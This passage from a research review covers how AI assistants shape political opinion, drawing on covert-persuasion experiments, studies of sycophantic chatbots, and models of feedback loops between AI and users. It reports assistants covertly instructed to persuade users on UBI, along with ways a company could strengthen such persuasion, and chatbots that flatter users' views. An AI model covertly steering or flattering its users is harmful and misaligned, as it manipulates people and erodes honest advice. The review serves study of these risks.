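Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. People are relatively open to persuasion on UBI, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants to keep talking to the assistant and added features that steered them towards economics. The participants were unusual too, since only about one in 1,100 people invited joined.

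But a determined company might achieve more than the experiment did. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by generating several replies and choosing the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. An assistant could also cite slanted sources. Participants had used the researchers' assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and knowing that the study might expose them to persuasive material may have put them on guard.

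The default model was also the less persuasive of the two on the platform. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one overt conversation about UBI shifted opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the default, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Only 28% of participants used Claude at any point in the eight weeks. A more persuasive model might have had more effect at each opportunity, but it could not have created many more opportunities without becoming conspicuous.

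The design also differs from a company's campaign to move a whole population in one direction. The assistant argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters, which would bring the two sides closer together, whereas a company promoting UBI would argue for it with everyone. In an unplanned analysis, the covert effect was 0.057 SD among opponents and 0.022 SD among supporters, probably because the assistant could more easily work in arguments for UBI. One-sided promotion might therefore have a somewhat larger effect than the overall figure suggests, at least among opponents.

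Finally, the researchers tested only one issue. A company could instead slant an assistant's answers to the left or right on everything from taxes to policing. Each slanted answer might have as little effect as a mention of UBI, but a user would encounter far more of them. Auditors would also find the slant more easily, because it would appear in answers to many different questions.

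## Assistants that agree or disagree with their users

Ordinary assistants tend to agree with their users, but in the broadest experiment so far, talking to one brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Chatbots that researchers told to be sycophantic have made users' political views slightly more extreme. Nobody has yet measured how months of talking to an assistant that agrees with them affects people's political opinions.

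Because assistants adapt to their users' apparent politics, as the *AI Pandering* audit found, sycophancy could polarise people without any intent to persuade.

### Agreeable chatbots and political views

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct political evidence, from three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The researchers told one version to validate the user's views and another to question them, and gave a third no special instructions. A comparison group chatted about cats and dogs.

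According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the validating version of the chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the comparison group and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The version without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. The study therefore shows that a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can make attitudes more extreme, but it does not show that ordinary chatbots do so.

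A later experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When chatbots supplied facts, agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did. Without facts, the two had similar effects. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports similar results for ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes to the system, and a sycophantic tone affected them less.

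Sycophancy also affects how people see their own conduct. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The experiments did not measure political opinion.

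### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Sycophancy can mislead even people who reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user states a hypothesis, and the assistant replies with an example. A sycophantic assistant picks the example to fit the hypothesis, but the user treats it as independent evidence.

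Suppose a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers. Users think it equally likely that the rule allows any even numbers or only even numbers that rise by two. One in ten of the sets allowed by the broad rule also fits the narrow one. When a user guesses the narrow rule, an assistant that agrees with its users gives an example that fits, such as 8-10-12. Such a set is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so the user's belief in that rule rises from 50% to 91%, even if the rule is wrong. If the broad rule were true, an unbiased assistant would give a set that disproves the guess, such as 2-8-14, nine times out of ten.

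Users who guess the broad rule get examples of that rule instead, and their belief in the narrow one falls to 9% on average. If half of all users make each guess, the average belief stays at 50%. Batista and Griffiths proved this more generally:

$$E[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here $p(h \mid d_0)$ is the probability that users assign to hypothesis $h$ after seeing the first evidence $d_0$, and $d_1$ is the assistant's example. The result assumes that people state each hypothesis with a probability proportional to how likely they think it is. In this model, a sycophantic assistant does not shift average opinion, but it can split people who began with identical beliefs into two groups confident in different hypotheses.

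An experiment tested the idea with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Each person saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and then got two more sets of numbers from the chatbot. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the chatbot behaved | Share who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sets that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
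| Praised the user, with no instruction about which sets to give | 11.8% |
| Gave sets that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot without special instructions increased people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did. More people dropped out of the random-sets group than out of any other, but about 25% of that group would have found the rule even if every dropout had failed.

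The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so the ordinary chatbot may still have been more useful than no chatbot. The task was a number puzzle that took about five minutes, whereas someone who asks an assistant about immigration policy also hears about it from other people and the news, which may supply the examples that a sycophantic assistant leaves out.

### Memory and conversation history

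An assistant that knows more about its users can adapt to them more closely. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these histories, or memory profiles based on them, and asked for advice on personal dilemmas.

Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or on GPT-5.1, which was the newest of the five models. Some models also became more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the increase may come from longer context rather than knowledge about the user.

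The students also rated political explanations that two of the models wrote with and without the students' histories. Explanations written with a student's history reflected the student's views more closely only when the model could work out those views, and then by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses about these views were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

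Personalisation affects some kinds of sycophancy differently from others. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of the nine models tested used more validating language when they had personal information about the user. They did not consistently accept the user's framing of a problem more often, and in one test they accepted it less often. If facts influence opinions more than validation does, a warmer tone alone may have little effect on what people believe.

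Both studies measured the models' answers, not changes in users' opinions.

### Opposite leanings, closer choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared the decisions people made with an ordinary assistant and with no assistant. Their 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on random assignment, they then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic version.

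The chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers wrote the ordinary version's instructions to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. They told the other version to help people feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards. To check how sycophantic each version was, they listed the arguments for and against each choice and had another AI model record which ones the chatbot raised.

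| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of arguments on the user's side | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings (SD) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in the gap, with 95% confidence interval | – | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still reduced the gap by about a fifth. Making it more sycophantic removed nearly all of that reduction but did not significantly widen the gap. An increase in the gap of more than about 0.04 SD is unlikely, based on a confidence interval calculated from the published standard error.

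The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Convergence was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in ten tasks, and divergence in only one, the price people would pay for coffee. With 30 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two results at that level in each direction. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

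Three yes-or-no tasks exaggerate the overall effect. Most people choose the option they lean towards, so if a chat makes some of them hesitate, the gap almost has to shrink. When the researchers replaced those three choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD.

Even the smaller figure contradicts what most specialists expected. Of 249 researchers surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would make choices diverge. Only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as that in the experiment. The survey covered sycophancy before divergence, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

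The experiment provides little evidence about partisan politics, however. One task concerned a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation, and others involved redistribution and carbon offsets. None involved a dispute such as abortion or gun control, where people's party loyalties are at stake.

### Would a more sycophantic market reverse the result?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

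Participants also liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, and marginally fewer wanted to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the alternative in their study was a chatbot that challenged the user. Ordinary assistants may already be as agreeable as people want. Companies also have reasons to limit sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an overly sycophantic update in 2025.

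### Discounting flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think people correct for an assistant's bias towards their views because they expect it. Similarly, someone who knows a friend praises every business plan can still learn something from how enthusiastic the praise is.

Suppose two users lean towards 60 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an honest assistant would recommend 50 to both. A sycophantic assistant shifts its advice towards each user's side. Each user subtracts the slant they expect from the advice, then moves halfway towards the result.

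| Actual slant | Slant users expect | Advice | Final choices | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 54 and 46 | 55 and 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 54 and 46 | 57 and 43 | 14 |
| 12 | 4 | 62 and 38 | 59 and 41 | 18 |
| 12 | 0 | 62 and 38 | 61 and 39 | 22 |

The gap between users' choices began at 20. Users who correctly anticipate how slanted the advice is make the same choices they would have made with honest advice. Slant they don't expect makes their choices converge less, and the choices diverge only when users expect no slant and the advice is more extreme than their own position.

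Some of the experiment's results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of its flattery, converged more than those who used it less often (p = 0.02). Conversations in which the assistant gave more objective facts also produced more convergence. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 SD, which suggests they learned something from it.

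But the table shows that people can converge without discounting the assistant's advice, provided the advice is less extreme than their own view. Frequent users may also differ in other ways, such as asking better questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with users deliberately correcting for slant, at least on politics. A better test would be to tell a random half of users how strongly the assistant favours their side. People who already correct for the slant should hardly change their choices.

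Three minutes is also too short for some feedback loops to develop. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which an assistant affirms a user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant affirms that too. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only one short conversation about each decision, so the experiment could not have detected a spiral that takes hours or weeks.

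### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies measured different outcomes and compared the assistants with different alternatives.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Ordinary assistant | Deliberately sycophantic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rathje and colleagues | Attitudes on political issues | Chat about pets | No significant change in extremity | More extreme and more certain |
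| Batista and Griffiths | Discovery of a number rule | Chatbot giving random examples | Far fewer found the rule | Fewer found the rule |
| Cheng and colleagues | Views of one's own conflicts | Less sycophantic AI | Not compared with no AI | Less willing to repair the conflict |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices, mostly economic | No chat | Convergence | No significant change |

Only two of these studies compared talking to an ordinary assistant with having no relevant conversation, and neither found that the assistant moved people further in the direction they already leaned. Batista and Griffiths compared their assistant with one that gave better evidence, so an assistant could be worse than that one and still be better than no assistant.

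Comparing a sycophantic assistant with a critical one can also make sycophancy look more harmful than it is, because the difference between the two groups of users includes any effect of the criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral assistant for comparison and found that a sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's perspective.

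People can become more confident in their choices even as those choices converge. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that their final decision was the best one for them, but not that their original leaning had been right. Rathje and colleagues instead measured certainty about political attitudes, which people had usually held before the conversation.

The topic probably explains some of the remaining difference. An assistant can tell most people something new about forecasting earnings, but people with firm views on gun control have already heard many of the arguments. They may also have more reason to accept arguments for their own side. That would explain why a deliberately sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes more extreme but did not make economic choices diverge. The two teams also gave their chatbots different instructions, so only an experiment with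 the same chatbots on both topics could show how much the topic matters.

### When researchers tell the assistant to disagree

Chatbots that disagree with people usually moderate their positions on an issue. In two experiments with 1,035 people, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against each participant's most polarised view, and positions became less polarised. Chatbots that listened actively and acknowledged the participant's view also improved the participant's feelings towards people who disagreed with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people trusted an opposing chatbot less than others but changed their opinions more after talking to it.

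In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instructed a chatbot to draw people towards the midpoint on American support for Ukraine. This chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and a significant difference remained a month later. But Walter had instructed the control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their views, so the difference may reflect both moderation in the first group and entrenchment in the control group.

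Walter's second experiment, on immigration, suggests that the arguments matter more than who or what delivers them. A chatbot, paid human persuaders and a written list of the same arguments each reduced polarisation by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them.

Conversations can also change how people feel about the other party without changing their own positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. It posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

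| Chatbot | Change in affective polarisation, in points | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | Cooler towards own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | Warmer towards the other party |

All three changes are relative to a chatbot that was from the participant's own party and agreed with them. Every group had a conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether that chatbot increased polarisation or left it unchanged. The result for the disagreeing chatbot from the other party disappeared when the researchers analysed only the people who had correctly identified its position.

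Agreement produced the largest improvement, because people did not expect it from the other party. But after at least four weeks, the effects on affective polarisation were no longer significant. Participants also found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, which could discourage them from seeking more.

Other evidence suggests that talking to a supposed political opponent can make people warmer towards the other side, even without persuasion. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 679 Democrats in which talking to a chatbot representing Republicans increased warmth towards Republicans by almost 0.6 SD. The comparison groups chatted about pets or played Space Invaders, so conversation or entertainment alone does not explain the result.

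Disagreement is not always better, though. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people wrote political arguments with an AI partner. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, those who argued for their own view became less polarised in their feelings about the parties than those who argued against it (by 0.21 SD). Overall, working with the AI did not significantly reduce affective polarisation compared with working without it.

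All these effects depended on instructions that assistants do not normally have. The results show that companies could build assistants that moderate people's opinions or reduce their hostility, but not that today's products do so by default.

### Days and weeks of use

The longest experiment on sycophancy itself lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Every other day, those with an assistant talked to it about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits.

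People's certainty in their views stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the sycophantic assistant than with the challenging one, but no higher than with the neutral one. The sycophantic assistant also did not significantly affect intellectual humility or make people rate themselves more favourably than the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found the latter effect after a single conversation.

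The sycophantic assistant had a clearer effect on where people wanted to turn for advice. Its users' preference for close friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. If something similar happened with politics, sycophancy could affect opinions indirectly, because people would hear fewer objections from friends. But the experiment did not measure political conversations or opinions.

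*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of personalising an assistant. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them based on a survey, or one that had no personal information about them. Personalisation had no significant effect on how close people felt to the assistant or on how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a later task.

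Repeated use had more effect than personalisation. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the assistant and to see it as more competent and useful, and they became more willing to follow its advice. After the first day, people with a personalised assistant were less willing to follow its advice than the others, perhaps because it seemed to know too much about them too soon.

Growing trust might make an assistant's later answers more influential than its first ones, but five days of relationship advice is weak evidence for political drift. Ibrahim and colleagues also reset the assistant's memory after each conversation, while Akbulut and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about people without varying how much it agreed with them. Neither trial tested an assistant that agrees more with a user as it learns their politics.

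## Feedback loops between one assistant and a whole population

In theory, an assistant that learns from its users' beliefs and influences them in turn could leave a whole population believing an early mistake. Mathematical models show how this would work, but their results depend on how strongly the assistant and its users influence each other, which nobody has measured for political opinions. Studies of ChatGPT conversations and Reddit comments have reported signs of this feedback loop. So far, changes in who was writing, what they were doing or how researchers took their measurements explain those signs at least as well as a loop does.

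An assistant's feedback loop starts with its training data, which reflects what people believe. Hundreds of millions of people then read the assistant's answers, and some of them change their minds a little. What they later write or tell the assistant can become training data for the next version. Recommenders have a feedback loop too, but they tailor their results to each user. An assistant's users all draw on the same model, so its loop could make a whole population's opinions more alike.

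### How an early mistake could become permanent

Lock-in means that a belief becomes dominant and so entrenched that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when a feedback loop would cause it. In the paper's model, one assistant and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same unknown number, such as how many jobs a policy would create. At every step, each of them makes a new measurement with some random error. The users also hear the assistant's current estimate and the assistant hears theirs, but the users never talk to one another.

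Each estimate comes with a level of confidence (formally its precision, or one divided by its variance), which grows as evidence accumulates. The assistant counts a fraction $\lambda_1$ of each user's confidence, and each user counts a fraction $\lambda_2$ of the assistant's. If $p$ is the confidence that comes from an agent's own measurements, $q$ a user's total confidence and $Q$ the assistant's, then

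$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 Q_t \qquad\qquad Q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 q_t$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a user's confidence two steps later:

$$q_{t+2} = p_{t+2} + \lambda_2\, p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\, q_t$$

The last term is confidence that users already had at the start. It has travelled to the assistant and back, and returned multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If that number is below 1, old confidence fades with each round trip and new measurements take over. If it is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. The earliest measurements then outweigh everything that people learn later. The condition for lock-in is therefore

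$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the left side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Small changes in trust around that point make a large difference.

| Trust in each direction (101 agents) | Multiplier per round trip | Weight of old confidence after five round trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
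| 0.2 | 4 | 1,024 |

The cause is double counting. Suppose a user reads one article, concludes that a policy will create jobs and says so to the assistant. A later version, trained partly on such conversations, tells the user that the policy will probably create jobs. The user takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects the user's own opinion, and becomes more confident. Later versions are then trained on that extra confidence. Sharing evidence this way is useful because the assistant also passes on what other people have found, but it causes overconfidence when what the user already knew isn't subtracted.

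Qiu and colleagues proved that, above the threshold, the group is certain to settle on a false value, but in their model any value that isn't exactly right counts as false. The average of 100 people's first measurements would typically miss the truth by about a tenth of one person's usual error, because independent errors largely cancel out. Lock-in would do much more damage if people's early errors were similar, for example because they had all read the same mistaken report.

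The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. If $\lambda_1$ stayed at 0.1 with a billion users, almost any trust in the assistant would cause lock-in, since $\lambda_2$ would only have to exceed 0.00000001. But the assistant would then be treating a billion overlapping opinions as separate pieces of evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the assistant took a plain average of its users, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the condition would become $\lambda_2 > 1$, so lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than themselves, regardless of the number of users.

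The model also leaves out forgetting, although most of the shift in opinion from a persuasive conversation about policy fades within months. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without human data also work against lock-in. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues more broadly that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult even if AI use is widespread.

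Qiu and colleagues tested whether the loop would also work with arguments in ordinary language by simulating 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising everyone's opinions. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the scale. In a debate about Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions started split around an average of 0.5 and ended near 0.9.

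Averaging alone cannot explain this shift, because an average of opinions would have stayed near 0.5. The language model must also have moved opinions away from 0.5, perhaps by favouring whichever view was slightly more common. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what could happen if people behaved like this language model.

### How an assistant changes whose views count

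A population can also end up with a distorted view because the assistant learns more from some people than from others. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied this with a model in which each person starts with one piece of evidence and never receives any more. Without AI, people repeatedly move to a weighted average of the beliefs around them. The assistant adds two equations:

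$$a(t+1) = \rho\, a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t) + \beta_i\, a(t)$$

Here $a$ is the assistant's answer and $p_i$ is person $i$'s belief. The training weight $\alpha_i$ is person $i$'s share of influence on the training data, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight person $i$ gives to person $j$. Reliance, $\beta_i$, is the weight person $i$ gives to the assistant. Persistence, $\rho$, is how much of its previous answer the assistant keeps, so a low $\rho$ means fast retraining.

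Everyone eventually agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between that consensus and the simple average of everyone's original evidence. The simple average is the right benchmark because all the evidence is equally good.

In a simple example, two people, A and B, start with beliefs of 0 and 1 and give each other's views the same weight as their own. A has written much more online, so the training weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Reliance and persistence are both 0.5. In the model, the assistant learns from their original beliefs while they talk to each other, and they start using it only afterwards.

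| Step | A's belief | B's belief | Assistant's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Nothing changes after step 2. Without the assistant, A and B would have stayed at 0.5, the simple average of their evidence. With it, they agree on 0.35, a learning gap of 0.15. A's evidence has 65% of the influence on the consensus instead of 50%, even though nobody lied and the assistant did not prefer either view.

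As in the experiment with ordinary chatbots, a study of polarisation would show A and B converging. Researchers would discover that the two had agreed on the wrong number only if they compared it with the original evidence.

### Retraining speed

The example shows reweighted influence and is not an argument against fast retraining. If persistence rises to 0.9, so that the assistant changes slowly, the consensus falls to 0.25 and the learning gap widens to 0.25, because the assistant's lopsided first answer lasts longer. With persistence of 0.1, the consensus is 0.39.

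Acemoglu and colleagues' result about speed concerns a society split into a majority and a minority, whose members mostly talk to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. Even without AI, the majority has 76% of the influence on the consensus but only 67% of the evidence. An assistant with well-chosen training weights could correct this imbalance.

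The researchers then asked whether a single set of weights would reduce the learning gap across a whole range of societies, some more segregated than others, however much each group relied on the assistant. They proved that essentially no set of weights can do this when retraining is faster than a certain threshold, but some can when it is slower. A rapidly retrained assistant copies people's current beliefs, which already give the majority too much influence, and feeds them back. Slower retraining keeps more of the earlier beliefs, which conversation within each group has distorted less.

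This test is demanding because a set of weights fails if it makes matters worse in even one of the societies considered, and the proof assumes that some of those societies are extremely segregated. In the example above, links within a group would have to be more than 40 times as likely as links between groups, though Acemoglu and colleagues say the result may hold under weaker conditions. A company that knew its users well could choose weights to suit them, even with fast retraining.

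Giving the minority extra weight is also an unreliable remedy. When people rely on the assistant only a little, the extra weight helps if segregation is moderate. With little segregation it overcorrects, and with a lot of segregation the two groups talk too rarely to reduce the assistant's tilt. Giving the majority a very large weight, above 80% in the example, always widens the learning gap, and widens it more as segregation increases.

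### One assistant or many

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared a single global assistant with local ones, each of which learns about one topic from the group that knows it first-hand. In their model, local assistants improve learning on every topic compared with having no assistant. Replacing them with a global assistant makes learning worse on at least one topic, because it uses the same training weights for every topic and so cannot favour farmers on farming and nurses on hospitals.

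This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The global assistant must use the same weights for every topic, whereas a real company could rely on different sources for medicine and for agriculture. The model also gives people who know nothing about a topic a starting belief of zero, which the global assistant counts as evidence, whereas a real assistant learns little about hospitals from farmers who never mention them. The result is therefore a good argument for choosing sources by topic, but a weaker one against having a single assistant.

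Errors can also circulate through the public and the training data in a different way. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, modelled the average amount of error in what people believe and in what an AI system produces. If nobody filters the AI's output, errors eventually die out when

$$s\,\big[(1-u)\,g + u\big] < 1$$

where $s$ is the share of errors that survive checking and forgetting at each step, $u$ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and $g$ is how much errors grow as people pass them on. Retraining speed does not appear in the condition, though it affects how long errors last.

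Bos and Bosi stress that the loop between AI and society can make errors grow without limit, but in their model this can happen only if the public would magnify errors faster than it corrects them even without AI. Without AI, errors die out if $sg$ is below 1, and $s$ is always below 1 because people catch some errors. The left side of their condition is a weighted average of $sg$ and $s$, so if $sg$ is below 1, the left side is too, however much AI people use.

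A separate assistant for every person would avoid a single shared loop, but it could hold each user back individually. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a personal assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user towards them. When circumstances change steadily, people adapt with a delay, and the assistant multiplies that delay by

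$$1 + \frac{\text{strength of the assistant's pull}}{\text{speed at which it updates its picture of the user}}$$

When both are at their default of 0.1, the delay doubles. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the pull exists, so the result depends on that assumption. It does show that keeping assistants separate would not rule out lock-in, because society could keep its variety of opinion while everyone became slower to change their mind.

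### AI that edits what people say to each other

Assistants can also influence opinion when no one asks them a political question and no company retrains a model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, based on arguments and posts that people had written. The models were told to preserve the writer's meaning but tended to shift it, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

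Such an edit may be too slight for the writer to object to, but readers respond to the edited version, and others then respond to them. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this by having people average their original opinion with what they read:

$$x_i(t+1) = k\, x_i(0) + (1-k)\sum_j W_{ij}\,\big[r\, x_j(t) + (1-r)\,\nu\big]$$

Here $k$ is how strongly people hold on to their original opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$. The part in square brackets is an edited post, which keeps a share $r$ of the writer's opinion and moves the rest of the way to the AI's neutral point $\nu$. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's average edit to people's original views multiplied by

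$$\frac{1-k}{k+(1-k)(1-r)}$$

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's neutral point is 0.7, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way there. The average edit is then 0.02. The final shift is about 0.04 if $k$ is 0.3 and about 0.09 if $k$ is 0.1. The anchor to people's original opinions keeps the shift from growing indefinitely, as in the anchored recommender models.

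In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom always used AI to edit their posts, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average edit. That ratio can be high even when the shift is small. The model assumes that readers take edited posts as the writers' own views. Experiments give this some support, since AI help distorted readers' impressions of writers' views even when the writers could edit and reject the text (*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*). But few people let AI edit every political post, and LinkedIn has withdrawn the post-improvement feature that Tsirtsis and colleagues used as their main example.

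The researchers also tested X's "Explain this post" button, which provides background from Grok on a post, by running X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the statements supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it. Most of the imbalance came from a single instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant. So one sentence in a system prompt can tilt the background that readers see, although the test did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

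### One turn of the loop in the laboratory

The clearest experimental evidence that bias can pass from people to AI and back comes from Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and their answers leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on those answers leaned further towards sad, and new participants who interacted with it became more biased in that direction.

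The researchers controlled each stage of the experiment, so changes in users or outside events cannot explain the result. But the experiment covered only one cycle of the loop, and few people have firm views about ambiguous faces. Qiu and colleagues consider such laboratory tasks unrepresentative of real use, so they looked for signs of the loop in people's conversations with ChatGPT.

### Falling diversity in ChatGPT conversations

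They used an earlier, smaller release of WildChat than Zu did, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people over a year. A language model extracted concepts from users' messages, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if all the concepts in a set of messages are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused on "value-laden" concepts, which concern morality, politics or religion.

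If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each new model version trained on more recent human data. The data supported the second prediction fairly well. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three model updates, and most other measures showed the same pattern.

The overall trends fit the hypothesis less well. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. A loop that narrowed everyone's ideas should have lowered diversity in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

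The downturns could also have occurred because each update attracted people with narrower interests. To check, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the updates. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). This makes a change in users a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in what people used the model for. If an update made the model better at writing fiction, for example, the same people might use it more for fiction and less for other things.

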